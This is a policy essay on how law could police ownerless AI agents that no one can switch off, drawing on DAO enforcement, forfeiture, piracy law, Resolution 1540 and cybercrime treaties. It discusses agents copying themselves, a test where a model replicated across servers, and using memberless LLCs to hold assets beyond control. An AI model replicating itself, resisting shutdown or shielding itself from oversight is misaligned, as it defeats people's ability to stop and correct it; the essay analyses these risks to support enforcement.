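The Ooki DAO case shows how a regulator can sue an organization that has no legal form. The company bZeroX ran software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a DAO whose members voted with tokens. Kistner told members that when regulators asked the founders to comply, they would be unable to do anything because they had given everything to the community.

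In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, fined the company and its founders $250,000 and sued the DAO separately. The DAO had no office or director to receive the papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several crypto groups objected, but the judge accepted the method. The judge also told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder if it could, and the CFTC served the founders.

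The judge treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a category that covers clubs and other groups that act together without forming a company. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to shut down its website. In a separate suit over a theft from the same software, another California judge allowed customers to argue that the token holders were partners, who could each be personally liable for the whole loss.

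An agent could also receive legal papers through a chat box, and might answer them. But an association needs people, and the CFTC argued that the token holders who voted were the association's members. An ownerless agent that had issued tokens with voting rights might fit that theory. One that simply held its own keys would have no members to sue, and a judgment against it would be worth only what the authorities could seize.

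### Suing the money

Courts don't always need a person as the defendant. If a ship damages another or its repair bill goes unpaid, a court can seize the ship and sell it, even when the owner is abroad or unknown. Lawyers call this an action *in rem*, against the thing itself. In 1827 the US Supreme Court applied the same idea to the *Palmyra*, a ship accused of attacking other vessels, and held that the government could bring a case against the ship without first convicting anyone.

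American civil forfeiture works in much the same way for the proceeds of crime. The government files a case against the property and announces it publicly. Anyone who claims an interest in the property can come forward, and if someone does, the government has to show that the property was probably connected to a crime. If nobody does, the government usually wins by default.

North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on about October 29, 2026, and investigators began freezing funds within minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) describes a November case to forfeit over $1.1 billion of the stolen money. Stone's *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (2026) reports that Circle had already frozen these coins and that the court has not yet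 ruled. Counting money from other sources, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion within four weeks of the theft, nearly half of the total.

This procedure works well for ownerless agents because it does not depend on finding an owner. If someone secretly controls the agent, they have to come forward and explain their interest in the money or lose it.

Forfeiture has limits, though. Binance was a large victim that noticed at once and had help from several agencies, while few prosecutors would open a case over a wallet containing a few hundred dollars. A court order also can't move bitcoin without the keys. And because forfeiture requires a link to a crime, it would not reach money that an agent had earned honestly. Some legal systems already have a rule that could reach that money. In England, property without an owner generally passes to the Crown,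 and a delegation agreement could ask its members to apply a similar rule to agents' wallets.

### Making the agent a legal person

Companies are legal persons although they aren't human, and some scholars would extend a limited version of this status to agents. Qu and colleagues discuss a version in which an agent could be sued, fined or restrained by a court, and required by law to carry insurance or post a bond. Their practical reason is that compensation and court orders need a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties. The status would not imply that the agent had anything like human rights.

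An agent with $200 can lose only $200, however much harm it does, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to be careful. Insurance or a bond would address this weakness. A bond would also slow copying. If each copy had to post a $1,000 bond, the blogging agent would need more than eight months to save for a copy, instead of five weeks.

But only agents that wanted to trade openly would comply. The main objection is that legal personality could become a liability shield. A company could release a risky agent that owns only $1,000 and tell victims to sue the agent. Qu and colleagues take this objection seriously and prefer to combine powers to freeze or seize the agent's funds with continuing liability for people who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. This seems better than personality alone because it gives victims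 more people to pursue.

### Strict liability for the launch

A legislature could go further and hold anyone who launches an unstoppable agent liable for whatever harm it does. The law already treats people who keep tigers or use explosives in roughly this way. A victim would have to prove who launched the agent, that nobody could switch it off, and that it or one of its descendants caused the harm, but not that the launcher had been careless.

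Such a rule would largely solve the problem of agents that alter themselves, because it would no longer matter whether the launcher could foresee the change. Developers could stay outside the rule by keeping a working off switch. Lawmakers would need to ensure that sanctions law did not punish developers for keeping one, as it might after the Tornado Cash ruling.

Strict liability would do nothing about launchers who stay anonymous. Qu and colleagues also doubt, probably rightly, that liability deters people who act out of curiosity, ideology or malice, particularly when launching an agent costs so little. But many early agents will probably pay their developers, and a developer who hopes to make money has more to lose and is easier to trace. Strict liability could therefore prevent many launches, but not the most dangerous ones.

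### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an agent may not need a new legal status, because American company law already offers a way to get something close to one. His argument, first published in 2014, concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose owners are called members. It runs roughly as follows:

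1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, commits it to act as a piece of software directs.
3. The person gives the company its assets and then withdraws, leaving it with no members.

The company could still own property, sign contracts and go to court, with the software making its decisions. Many state laws dissolve an LLC after a set period without members, often 90 days, but Bayern argues that some let the operating agreement override this. In another version, two companies own each other, so neither is ever without a member.

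The legal scholar Matthew Scherer replied that this misreads the statutes, which were never meant to let a company run indefinitely without people, and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the loophole seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He warned that such companies would appeal most to criminals, and that states might be slow to ban them because they compete for company registrations.

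Scherer's reply is persuasive when the court knows the facts. But registration offices usually don't check whether a company's members have left, so an agent might use a company with no members for years before a court examined it. A company would help an agent most in lawful trade, where the agent could use it to rent property and sue customers who didn't pay. It would also give the authorities a registered address and bank accounts they could seize, so an agent trying to hide might be better off without a company.

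The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws in 2022 and 2024, respectively, that deny legal personality to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or managing companies. Denying AI legal personality does not by itself close Bayern's loophole, because the legal person there is the company, not the software. The Ohio bill's ban on managing companies comes closer, but to enforce it, someone would still have to discover that an AI agent was making a company's decisions.

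## What does piracy law show about policing actors under no state?

Piracy law shows that states may rarely use a right to act against outlaws, even when every state has it. From 1998 to 2009, courts relying on that right heard cases over only 17 of 1,158 pirate attacks. Piracy off Somalia later collapsed, probably more because ships became harder to capture than because pirates feared a trial. Piracy law fits ownerless agents badly because the machines they run on are usually in some state's territory, but the law on ships without nationality offers a useful model.

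### The rules for pirates

The modern rules are in the United Nations' *High Seas*, part of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 101 defines piracy as an illegal act of violence, detention or plunder that meets three conditions:

- The crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft commit it for private ends.
- It takes place on the high seas or somewhere else outside every state's jurisdiction.
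- If it takes place on the high seas, its target is another ship or aircraft, or the people or property on board.

Passengers who take over the ship they are on are therefore not pirates, and neither is a gang that robs a ship in port. Roach (2010) explains in *Countering Piracy Off Somalia* that the rules apply only beyond a country's territorial sea, which extends at most 12 nautical miles from the coast. The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, notes that widening the definition would require amending the convention.

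Article 100 requires all states to cooperate "to the fullest possible extent" against piracy on the high seas. Under Article 105, any state may seize a pirate ship there, arrest the people on board and try them in its own courts. Only warships and other authorized government ships or aircraft may seize the ship. A state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds must compensate the country whose flag the ship flies.

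### Why any state may try a pirate

*Universal jurisdiction* is the right of any state to try certain crimes, wherever they happened and whoever committed them. For centuries, piracy was the only crime it covered. After the Second World War, states extended it to other crimes, including genocide and torture.

Kontorovich (2019), in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, gives a more practical explanation for universal jurisdiction over piracy than the traditional one, that pirates are the enemies of all mankind. Pirates used tricks that made it hard to establish the nationality of ships and victims, so a country with a probable connection to an attack often could not prove it in court. Universal jurisdiction made that proof unnecessary. Garrod, in *The Emergence of “Universal Jurisdiction” in Response to Somali Piracy*, also criticizes the idea that piracy is the model universal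 crime and points out how little empirical research supports it.

A state that has the right to prosecute pirates must still pay for the trial. Suppose that trying and imprisoning a pirate crew costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of damage, spread evenly over 100 states. The world gains $9 million, but the state that holds the trial gets only $100,000 of the benefit and loses $900,000, so each state would rather leave the job to another.

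In the early twentieth century, even Britain, then the strongest naval power, was reluctant to pay to protect British ships from pirates. Kontorovich describes how the British government made shipping companies pay for this protection in Chinese waters.

### Ships without nationality

A ship normally has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and on the high seas only that state has jurisdiction over it. Foreign warships may not board it without permission. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes an exception if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or unauthorized broadcasting, or to suspect that the ship has no nationality. The warship's officers first check the ship's documents and may search further if they are still suspicious. If the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation.

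A ship without nationality is the closest legal parallel to an ownerless agent. Officers can inspect it without suspecting a crime, because no state is responsible for it. A similar rule would let authorities inspect an agent solely because nobody answers for it. This would fill a gap in existing controls, since civil forfeiture requires a link to a crime and a stablecoin company needs a reason to freeze a wallet.

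Under the convention, a ship that sails under two or more flags and uses whichever is convenient cannot rely on any of them, and other states may treat it as having no nationality. Likewise, an agent that named one owner to its bank and another to its hosting company could lose the protection of both owners.

This model has two weaknesses. The convention lets a warship board a ship without nationality but, unlike the rule for pirates, does not expressly let it seize the ship or try the crew. Registration can also mean little. The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, yet many owners register ships under "flags of convenience" in countries with which they have little connection. A country could likewise sell registrations for agents and check almost nothing.

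### How often states prosecute

Kontorovich and Art (2010), in *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy*, counted how often states used their right to try pirates. They used reports collected by the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, to identify attacks and attempted attacks in international waters, then looked for criminal proceedings based on universal jurisdiction.

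| Period | Attacks | Prosecutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 754 | 4 | 0.53% |
| 2008–2009 | 404 | 13 | 3.22% |
| Whole period | 1,158 | 17 | 1.47% |

The true share is probably even lower, because many shipping companies don't report failed attacks. But the count leaves out trials by states with an ordinary claim to jurisdiction, such as the flag state. Such trials would have to be very common to raise the share much, and Kontorovich and Art found local investigations in fewer than 150 of the attacks. As a rough comparison, American police at the time solved about 27% of robberies.

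Before 2008, few states tried to catch foreign pirates. Later, navies caught hundreds and released many of them, a practice known as "catch and release". Governments cited weak evidence and the cost of imprisonment, and some may have feared that the suspects would apply for asylum. In December 2009 the Dutch navy freed a group whom victims had photographed, because the European Union could not find a country willing to try them.

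Jack Lang, the UN's special adviser on Somali piracy, found that states had prosecuted about a third of captured pirates from 2008 to early 2010 but fewer than 10% since autumn 2010, according to Bruxelles2's *The impunity of pirates and the risk of destabilization* (2011).

A trial could also fail because a key witness would not cooperate. In 1999 Indonesian pirates seized the *Alondra Rainbow*, a Japanese-owned ship, and the Indian navy caught them. An Indian court sentenced 15 men to seven years in prison, but a higher court acquitted them in 2005. The ship's Japanese captain had refused to identify the men in court, perhaps because he feared revenge from other pirates.

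### Somalia from 2008

Somali pirates could attack a ship on the high seas and then flee into Somalia's territorial sea, where the law of piracy did not apply. On June 2, 2008, the UN Security Council's Resolution 1816 allowed foreign navies to follow them there with the permission of Somalia's transitional government. That December, Resolution 1851 extended this authority to operations on land. All the Council's resolutions on Somali piracy passed unanimously, according to Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2021).

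Somalia's consent made policing pirates there much easier. Its government had largely collapsed and welcomed the help. By contrast, Indonesia and Malaysia had rejected an American offer to help hunt pirates in the Strait of Malacca because they feared for their sovereignty. Indonesia also insisted that Resolution 1816 should not create a new general rule of international law.

About 20 countries sent ships to the area. Most did not want to try the pirates at home, so the United States and European states arranged to transfer suspects to Kenya, which took 12 of the 13 universal jurisdiction cases in 2008 and 2009. In April 2010 Kenya said it would take no more cases, complaining that its partners had not given the help they promised. It later softened this position. Seychelles also began trying pirates, but it is far smaller and could not handle as many cases.

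The table shows the number of attacks over time. The figures up to 2009 are Kontorovich and Art's for East Africa. The later figures are the International Maritime Bureau's counts off Somalia, as reported in MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026). The Bureau, a shipping industry body, uses a broader definition, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

| Period | Attacks |
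|---|---|
| 2006 | 18 |
| 2007 | 33 |
| 2008 | 117 |
| 2009 | 204 |
| 2010 and 2011 | More than 200 a year |
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 5 |
| January–July 2026 | 13 |

Piracy off Somalia cost the world economy almost $7 billion in 2011, according to *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a British defense research institute. Piracy there collapsed in the first half of 2012, and pirates hijacked only three commercial ships off the Horn of Africa in the almost 14 years that followed.

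### Why did the attacks stop?

RUSI credits the collapse of piracy to naval patrols, armed private guards and better precautions by ships, such as sailing faster and farther from the coast. Fear of prison was probably not the main cause, since navies were releasing more than 90% of captured pirates shortly before the collapse. But navies often destroyed pirates' weapons and equipment, even when they released the crew.

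Patrols cannot fully explain the decline either, because attacks stayed above 200 a year for three years after the warships arrived. Changes on land explain even less, since RUSI argues that the conditions that made piracy possible 15 years ago have not changed. The attacks therefore apparently stopped without Somalia becoming a stable state.

The return of piracy is a second test of whether armed guards work. From late April to September 23, 2026, pirates seized six commercial ships, and on that date they still held four of them, with more than 60 sailors. None of the six had armed guards. This fits the view that guards work, but the evidence would be stronger if RUSI also gave the share of passing ships that carried them.

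Too much else had changed for anyone to isolate one cause. The number of foreign warships had fallen since 2021, and in 2026 more of them left for the straits of Hormuz and Bab el-Mandeb. The shipping industry had stopped classifying the area as high-risk in January 2023. War in Iran pushed more traffic past Somalia, higher oil prices made tankers more valuable, and the sea was unusually calm.

Legal authority seems to have mattered less than ships and guards. In February 2022, Somalia opposed another extension of the UN measures, saying they had achieved their purpose (Binnie, *Somalia opposes extension of UN piracy resolution*). The measures expired on March 3, but the United Nations (2022) still recorded no piracy off Somalia that year.

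Warnings alone did not protect ships off Somalia in 2026. On April 20, police in the Somali region of Puntland reported that pirates had taken a fishing boat, and the EU's naval force warned all ships nearby. The next day the force reported an attack on the tanker *Honour 25*, whose last known position was 28 nautical miles from the fishing boat (EUNAVFOR's *Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia*).

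### Would similar rules work for AI agents?

An ownerless agent would rarely count as a pirate under the existing definition, because it has no crew and usually attacks computers on land. A new treaty could change the definition, but the high seas would still be a poor comparison. A pirate ship may be hundreds of miles from any state's territory, while an agent normally runs on a server in a country whose police can already enter the building.

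Somalia's territorial sea is the better comparison. A country that cannot act against a server on its territory might invite other states in, as Somalia did. A country that is able to act but unwilling will probably refuse them entry, and a universal right to try offenders would not give foreign police a right to enter. Criminal groups pose the same problem. British and American police knew who led LockBit but could not arrest him in Russia.

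Some costs would be lower for agents than for pirates. Prosecuting and punishing a pirate takes a court, an interpreter and years in prison, whereas a government that finds an agent on a machine within its reach can switch the agent off and keep a copy as evidence. In the earlier example, the state's share of the benefit was $100,000, so if stopping an agent prevented as much damage and cost $50,000, the state would gain by acting alone. But it would first have to find the agent, and copies in other countries could keep running.

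Kontorovich has long warned against treating piracy as a precedent for other crimes. In *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction* (Kontorovich, 2004), he predicted that efforts to extend universal jurisdiction to human rights offenses would fail because states had too little to gain. By 2019 he described universal jurisdiction as a small but stable part of international law, used mostly against migrants whom European countries could not send home. This suggests that states use it mainly when they are left to deal with the offender themselves. They would probably treat ownerless AI agents the same way, acting when the victims or the machines were theirs.

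*Law of the sea*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, applies the law to cyberspace more narrowly. It discusses whether a state could use cyber means to exercise its right to visit a ship. This would be a new way to inspect ships and would not extend the law to software that behaves like a ship.

Three other parts of piracy law seem worth borrowing:

- Proof: if an agent hides where it runs and who launched it, a court could hear a victim's case without first establishing which country it belongs to.
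- Remote harm: any state that can receive an unauthorized broadcast from the high seas may prosecute the broadcaster. States could likewise claim jurisdiction over people who launch agents that cause harm on their territory.
- Mutiny: if the crew of a warship mutinies and turns to piracy, the law treats the ship as a private one. A similar rule for an agent that escaped from a government would let other states act against it without treating its attacks as that government's.

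A government could abuse the mutiny rule by claiming that an agent it still controlled had escaped. Other states could ask the government to prove its claim by helping to shut the agent down.

Somalia's experience also suggests putting more effort into defense than into trials. Fixing software flaws and securing servers would protect potential victims whether or not anyone could find the agent's owner, much as guards protected ships whose attackers were never tried. But that protection lasts only while people keep paying for it, and a long quiet period makes it look like a waste of money.

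## Can every state be obliged to police actors on its territory?

International law can oblige every state to police actors on its territory. Piracy law mostly gives states a right to act, which they seldom use, but the UN Security Council can turn such a right into a duty. In 2004 it ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers, and most states have since passed at least some of the required laws. A similar order could help against ownerless agents in countries that are willing to act but unprepared, though it would do much less about a state that could act and prefers not to, as Russia's treatment of ransomware gangs shows.

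### The smuggling network behind Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and found parts for enrichment centrifuges on board. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts, which were being shipped to Libya through Dubai. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

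The treaties on these weapons bind governments, but Khan's suppliers were private businesses, and some worked in countries that had no law against what they were doing. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010. The Malaysian company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

President George W. Bush asked for a Security Council resolution in a speech to the UN in September 2003. The Council's five permanent members then debated a draft for months before other countries saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on April 28, 2004.

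### What every state has to do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) applies to any "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It requires every state to:

- give no support to such actors if they try to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- pass and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire, transport or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does
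- keep track of weapons-related materials, guard them, and control their export, transit and financing

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, and introduced each of these demands with the word "decides". UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so the demands bind states that never voted on them. Other paragraphs only "call upon" states to act, for example by strengthening existing treaties. Chatham House's legal briefing *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that a Council resolution was quicker than negotiating a treaty. It also pointed out that the resolution does not authorize force, so its success would depend on the monitoring committee and the states that supported it.

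### How well have states complied?

That committee, the 1540 Committee, consists of all 15 Council members. States had six months to send it a first report on their laws and controls. The Council created it for two years at most but has kept renewing it, and in 2022 extended its mandate to November 30, 2032. By the time of that extension, eight of the UN's 193 members had never reported, according to the United Nations.

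The committee also records which measures each state has adopted and periodically reviews the results, because filing a report doesn't prove that a state has acted. It counted about 140 states with laws against the spread of all three kinds of weapon in 2011, up from about 65 in 2006. Later reviews found more progress but also lasting gaps, for example in securing biological materials.

This is good evidence that the resolution changed laws, although some states would have passed them anyway. It is harder to tell whether the resolution prevented any attacks, because no terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon either before or since 2004.

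Resolution 1540 still has powerful supporters. In March 2026 the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan told the Council that it was the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind (*Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*). She also praised the committee's first voluntary guide to national export controls. The committee took more than 20 years to produce one, which shows how slowly this kind of system develops.

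### Is it fair, and does it have teeth?

In 2004, some governments, including India and Pakistan, objected that the Council was acting as a legislature for the world. The objection has force, because fifteen governments wrote rules for all the others, and the five with a veto could block any rule they disliked. Supporters could point to the Charter, the unanimous vote, and the fact that the resolution lets each state write its own laws and leaves existing weapons treaties unchanged. These replies work for an urgent danger that nearly everyone recognizes, but they would be weaker if the Council tried to impose a general limit on how much work people may delegate to AI.

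Many small states also lack the lawyers, customs officers and equipment to comply. The resolution invites richer states to help on request, and the committee matches offers with requests, but a government may not request help if it doesn't know what it lacks.

There is also no set penalty for a state that fails to meet the obligation. The Council said only that it would monitor progress and take "further decisions" if necessary. One argument for this approach is that threatening a poor country would not give it a working customs service, and that states report more openly when a report can't be used to punish them. That makes sense for weak states but doesn't address a state that is protecting the offenders.

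### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

States may already have a more general duty. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because the mines could not have been laid without its knowledge and it had failed to warn the ships. The judges relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

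The Corfu Channel judgment fits ownerless agents well, because the victim did not have to identify the culprit. It is harder to show that the host state knew about the threat. Albania watched its coast closely, while a government usually has no idea what runs on a rented server. A victim state could solve this by sending the host state the server's address and evidence of the attack, after which the host state could hardly claim not to know.

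The judgment also set limits on self-help. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. The court found that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Albania did not agree to pay compensation until 1992.

Governments disagree about whether the duty applies online. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said it does. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that it is binding there, and a 2015 report by UN experts listed it among voluntary norms. Even supporters mostly reject a duty to monitor all networks for wrongdoing, with good reason, because it would give every government an excuse for mass surveillance. But without such a duty, a state could avoid learning about agents on its territory until somebody complained.

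### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

A treaty can set out duties in much more detail. The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025, and 71 states and the European Union signed it at the ceremony, according to the United Nations. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires members to criminalize hacking, online fraud and laundering the proceeds. Their authorities must be able to search and seize computers and to order people to preserve data.

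Two articles matter particularly for AI agents. Article 28 covers the power to copy data on a seized computer and then remove the data or make it inaccessible, which is roughly what stopping an agent would involve. Under Article 37, a country that won't extradite a suspect because the suspect is its own citizen must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the country seeking extradition asks.

However, the offenses all require intent. Article 11 covers people who make or distribute a hacking program, but only if they intend someone to use it for a crime. It would probably not cover a person who releases an unstoppable translation agent, even if the agent later began extorting people.

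The treaty is also far from taking effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries had signed by early December 2026, but only three of the necessary 40 had ratified. The United States had not signed. Qatar is one of the three, and the other two, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, ratified in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar and Vietnam both opted out of the clause that would let other members take them to the International Court of Justice. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime found that members have not agreed on how to run the treaty once it is in force, mainly because they disagree about the role of outside groups.

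Many human rights groups would prefer that the UN Convention on Cybercrime never take effect. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), which 18 other organizations signed, objects most strongly to the rules on sharing evidence. These rules cover any "serious crime", meaning any offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years under domestic law. In some countries that includes criticizing the government or having a same-sex relationship. The statement adds that the treaty does too little to protect journalists and security researchers, and has no procedure for suspending states that abuse it.

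Under the convention, a state can refuse to help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, and it need not extradite anyone it believes is wanted for their political opinions. But the government that receives the request decides whether to apply these safeguards. They would do little for a dissident whose data is held by a government that shares the views of the one requesting it.

A duty to police AI agents would have the same problem, because a government told to search every server for agents could also use the order to search for its critics.

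### Pressure without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets states to act without a treaty or a Council resolution. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It writes standards, sends assessors to check whether countries meet them, and publishes two lists of those that fall short. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems under supervision. FATF asks other governments to take countermeasures against those on the "black list".

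The lists work mainly through banks, which see a listed country as a riskier place to do business. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That is a very large effect, and some of it might reflect other troubles that listed countries often have. A 2016 study of payment records by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer cross-border payments and no change in the number they sent. Other research on bank flows to offshore centers found no effect on average.

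The effect on laws is clearer. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than other countries, especially if they depended more on international markets. A list may therefore work even if investors react less than governments fear.

FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, so it already has some influence over exchanges that agents or criminals might use. But by April 2025, only 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed were largely compliant with these rules.

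A similar list for computing could name countries whose hosts keep serving ownerless agents after being warned. Cloud companies and banks might then charge customers there more or refuse them. This would put the most pressure on small countries that want foreign data centers. These countries are also the most likely to need help rather than pressure, so it would be sensible to offer help first.

### Ransomware gangs in Russia

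A state that is able but unwilling to act is the hardest case for all these tools. Chainalysis estimated that about 74% of ransomware income in 2021, or more than $400 million, went to groups probably linked to Russia. Some of these groups wrote software that checks a computer's language settings and does not attack Russian machines. This suggests an informal bargain in which the police do not pursue gangs that avoid Russian victims.

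Russia has shown that it can act against ransomware gangs on its territory. In May 2021 an attack by the gang DarkSide shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. President Biden pressed President Putin about ransomware that summer. In January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided another gang, REvil, at the United States' request and detained 14 people. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and cooperation soon collapsed. Courts convicted eight of those arrested, mainly of payment fraud, and released four of them in 2025 for time served.

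The gangs' income was about 0.02% of Russia's GDP, so money is unlikely to explain the state's tolerance. The arrests suggest that Russia treats the gangs partly as something to bargain with, which makes its cooperation depend on the rest of its relations with the West.

None of the legal tools changes this much:

- Security Council: Russia has a veto, so it could block any penalty against itself.
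- General duty over territory: other states could cite it to justify countermeasures, but Russia could deny knowing about an attack or dispute the evidence.
- Cybercrime convention: Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens. As a member it would have to submit such cases to its prosecutors, who could decide not to pursue them.
- FATF: it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not list it in the two years that followed, although Ukraine kept asking. Sanctions had by then already cut Russia off from much Western finance, so a listing would have had less effect.

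Russia, which first proposed the cybercrime convention, planned to submit it to its parliament by the end of 2026. It intends to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. If the reservations exclude the International Court of Justice, other members will have no court in which to challenge a refusal to prosecute.

It might be easier to oblige states to police ownerless agents than ransomware gangs, because a government cannot rely on these agents to spare its own citizens. It also cannot use agents that nobody controls as a bargaining chip. But a state might still tolerate agents that mostly harm its rivals.

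### What a duty for AI would have to require

The table adapts the main parts of Resolution 1540 to AI agents.

| Resolution 1540 | Possible duty for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking weapons | Give no money, computing or shelter to ownerless agents or criminal groups using AI | Covert support is easy to deny |
| Make their activities a crime | Make it a crime to release an agent that nobody can stop | Many launchers will be anonymous |
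| Keep track of dangerous materials and guard them | Require computing providers to identify large customers and stop an agent when told to | Computing is everywhere and mostly harmless |
| Control exports and financing | Control resale of advanced chips and payments to known ownerless agents | Small deals are hard to see |
| Help states that ask | Share tools, investigators and captured copies | Spreading agents leave little time |
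| Report to a committee | Report agents found, stopped and still running | States may hide failures |

The new crime would need careful wording. It could apply to anyone who deliberately launches an agent able to pay for its own computing, knowing that no person will be able to shut it down. This would cover someone who seals an agent's keys in hardware and then abandons it, but not a developer who publishes an open-weight model or an owner who loses a password. The prosecution would not have to prove that the launcher wanted the agent to commit crimes, a requirement that creates the gap in the cybercrime convention.

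Computing providers would need the power to act as well as a duty to identify customers. The authorities in each country should be able to order a host to pause an agent, save a copy as evidence and freeze any funds the agent can reach. They would not need to suspect a crime, just as they do not with ships without nationality. An owner who came forward could ask a court to reverse the order.

States would have to help each other much faster than they do under existing treaties. The cybercrime convention lets authorities have data preserved for up to 90 days while they seek access to it. In Palisade's test, a model copied itself from server to server in under an hour each time. A 24-hour deadline for responding to requests would be fast enough for an agent that saves for weeks before it copies itself, but stopping a worm would require automatic measures agreed in advance.

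Nuclear materials are also rare, and Resolution 1540 could build on treaties that already defined what to control. No comparable treaty defines an ownerless agent. Like other controls on computing, the duty would also be weakened by any state that did not comply. If 185 states complied and eight did not, an agent could still rent computing power from hosts in those eight.

### Actual proposals in 2025 and 2026

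The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, came closest to the new crime. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its organizers' examples included bans on systems that copy themselves without human permission and on systems that people cannot immediately switch off. The bans targeted developers, and the call did not specify how states should police people who ignore them.

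Governments have concentrated on adding a protocol to the cybercrime convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the main drafts. China's draft would make it a crime to deliberately spread false information using AI. It would also allow companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services to be held liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI along with extremism, "historical content" and much else, and would expand electronic surveillance.

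Of these, the Chinese liability rule comes closest to imposing a duty on computing providers. Its "should have known" standard would cover a host that chose not to look, but it would also encourage hosts to spy on all their customers. As Anjum and Abdalla describe the two drafts, neither makes it a crime to release an agent that nobody can stop.

Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the EU want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds new crimes. Anjum and Abdalla agree, because the convention is technology-neutral and already covers hacking with AI. That is right for criminals who use AI as a tool, but ownerless agents are more likely to fall into a real gap, since the convention's offenses depend on a person's intent. Negotiators are due to meet from January 18 to 29, 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026).

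The Security Council has been more cautious. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on December 31, 2025. In September 2026 the whole Council expressed concern about terrorists' use of new technologies and said states need to cooperate against it, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). Neither statement requires states to do anything. The UAE Mission to the UN has linked AI to Resolution 1540, but its concern was that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

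To go further, the Council would first have to decide that ownerless agents threaten international peace. Security Council Report (2026), from an independent organization that follows the Council, argues that such threats can now come from a line of code or "an autonomous action". The Council acted on nuclear smuggling only after investigators exposed Khan's network, but nobody has yet confirmed that an ownerless agent exists.
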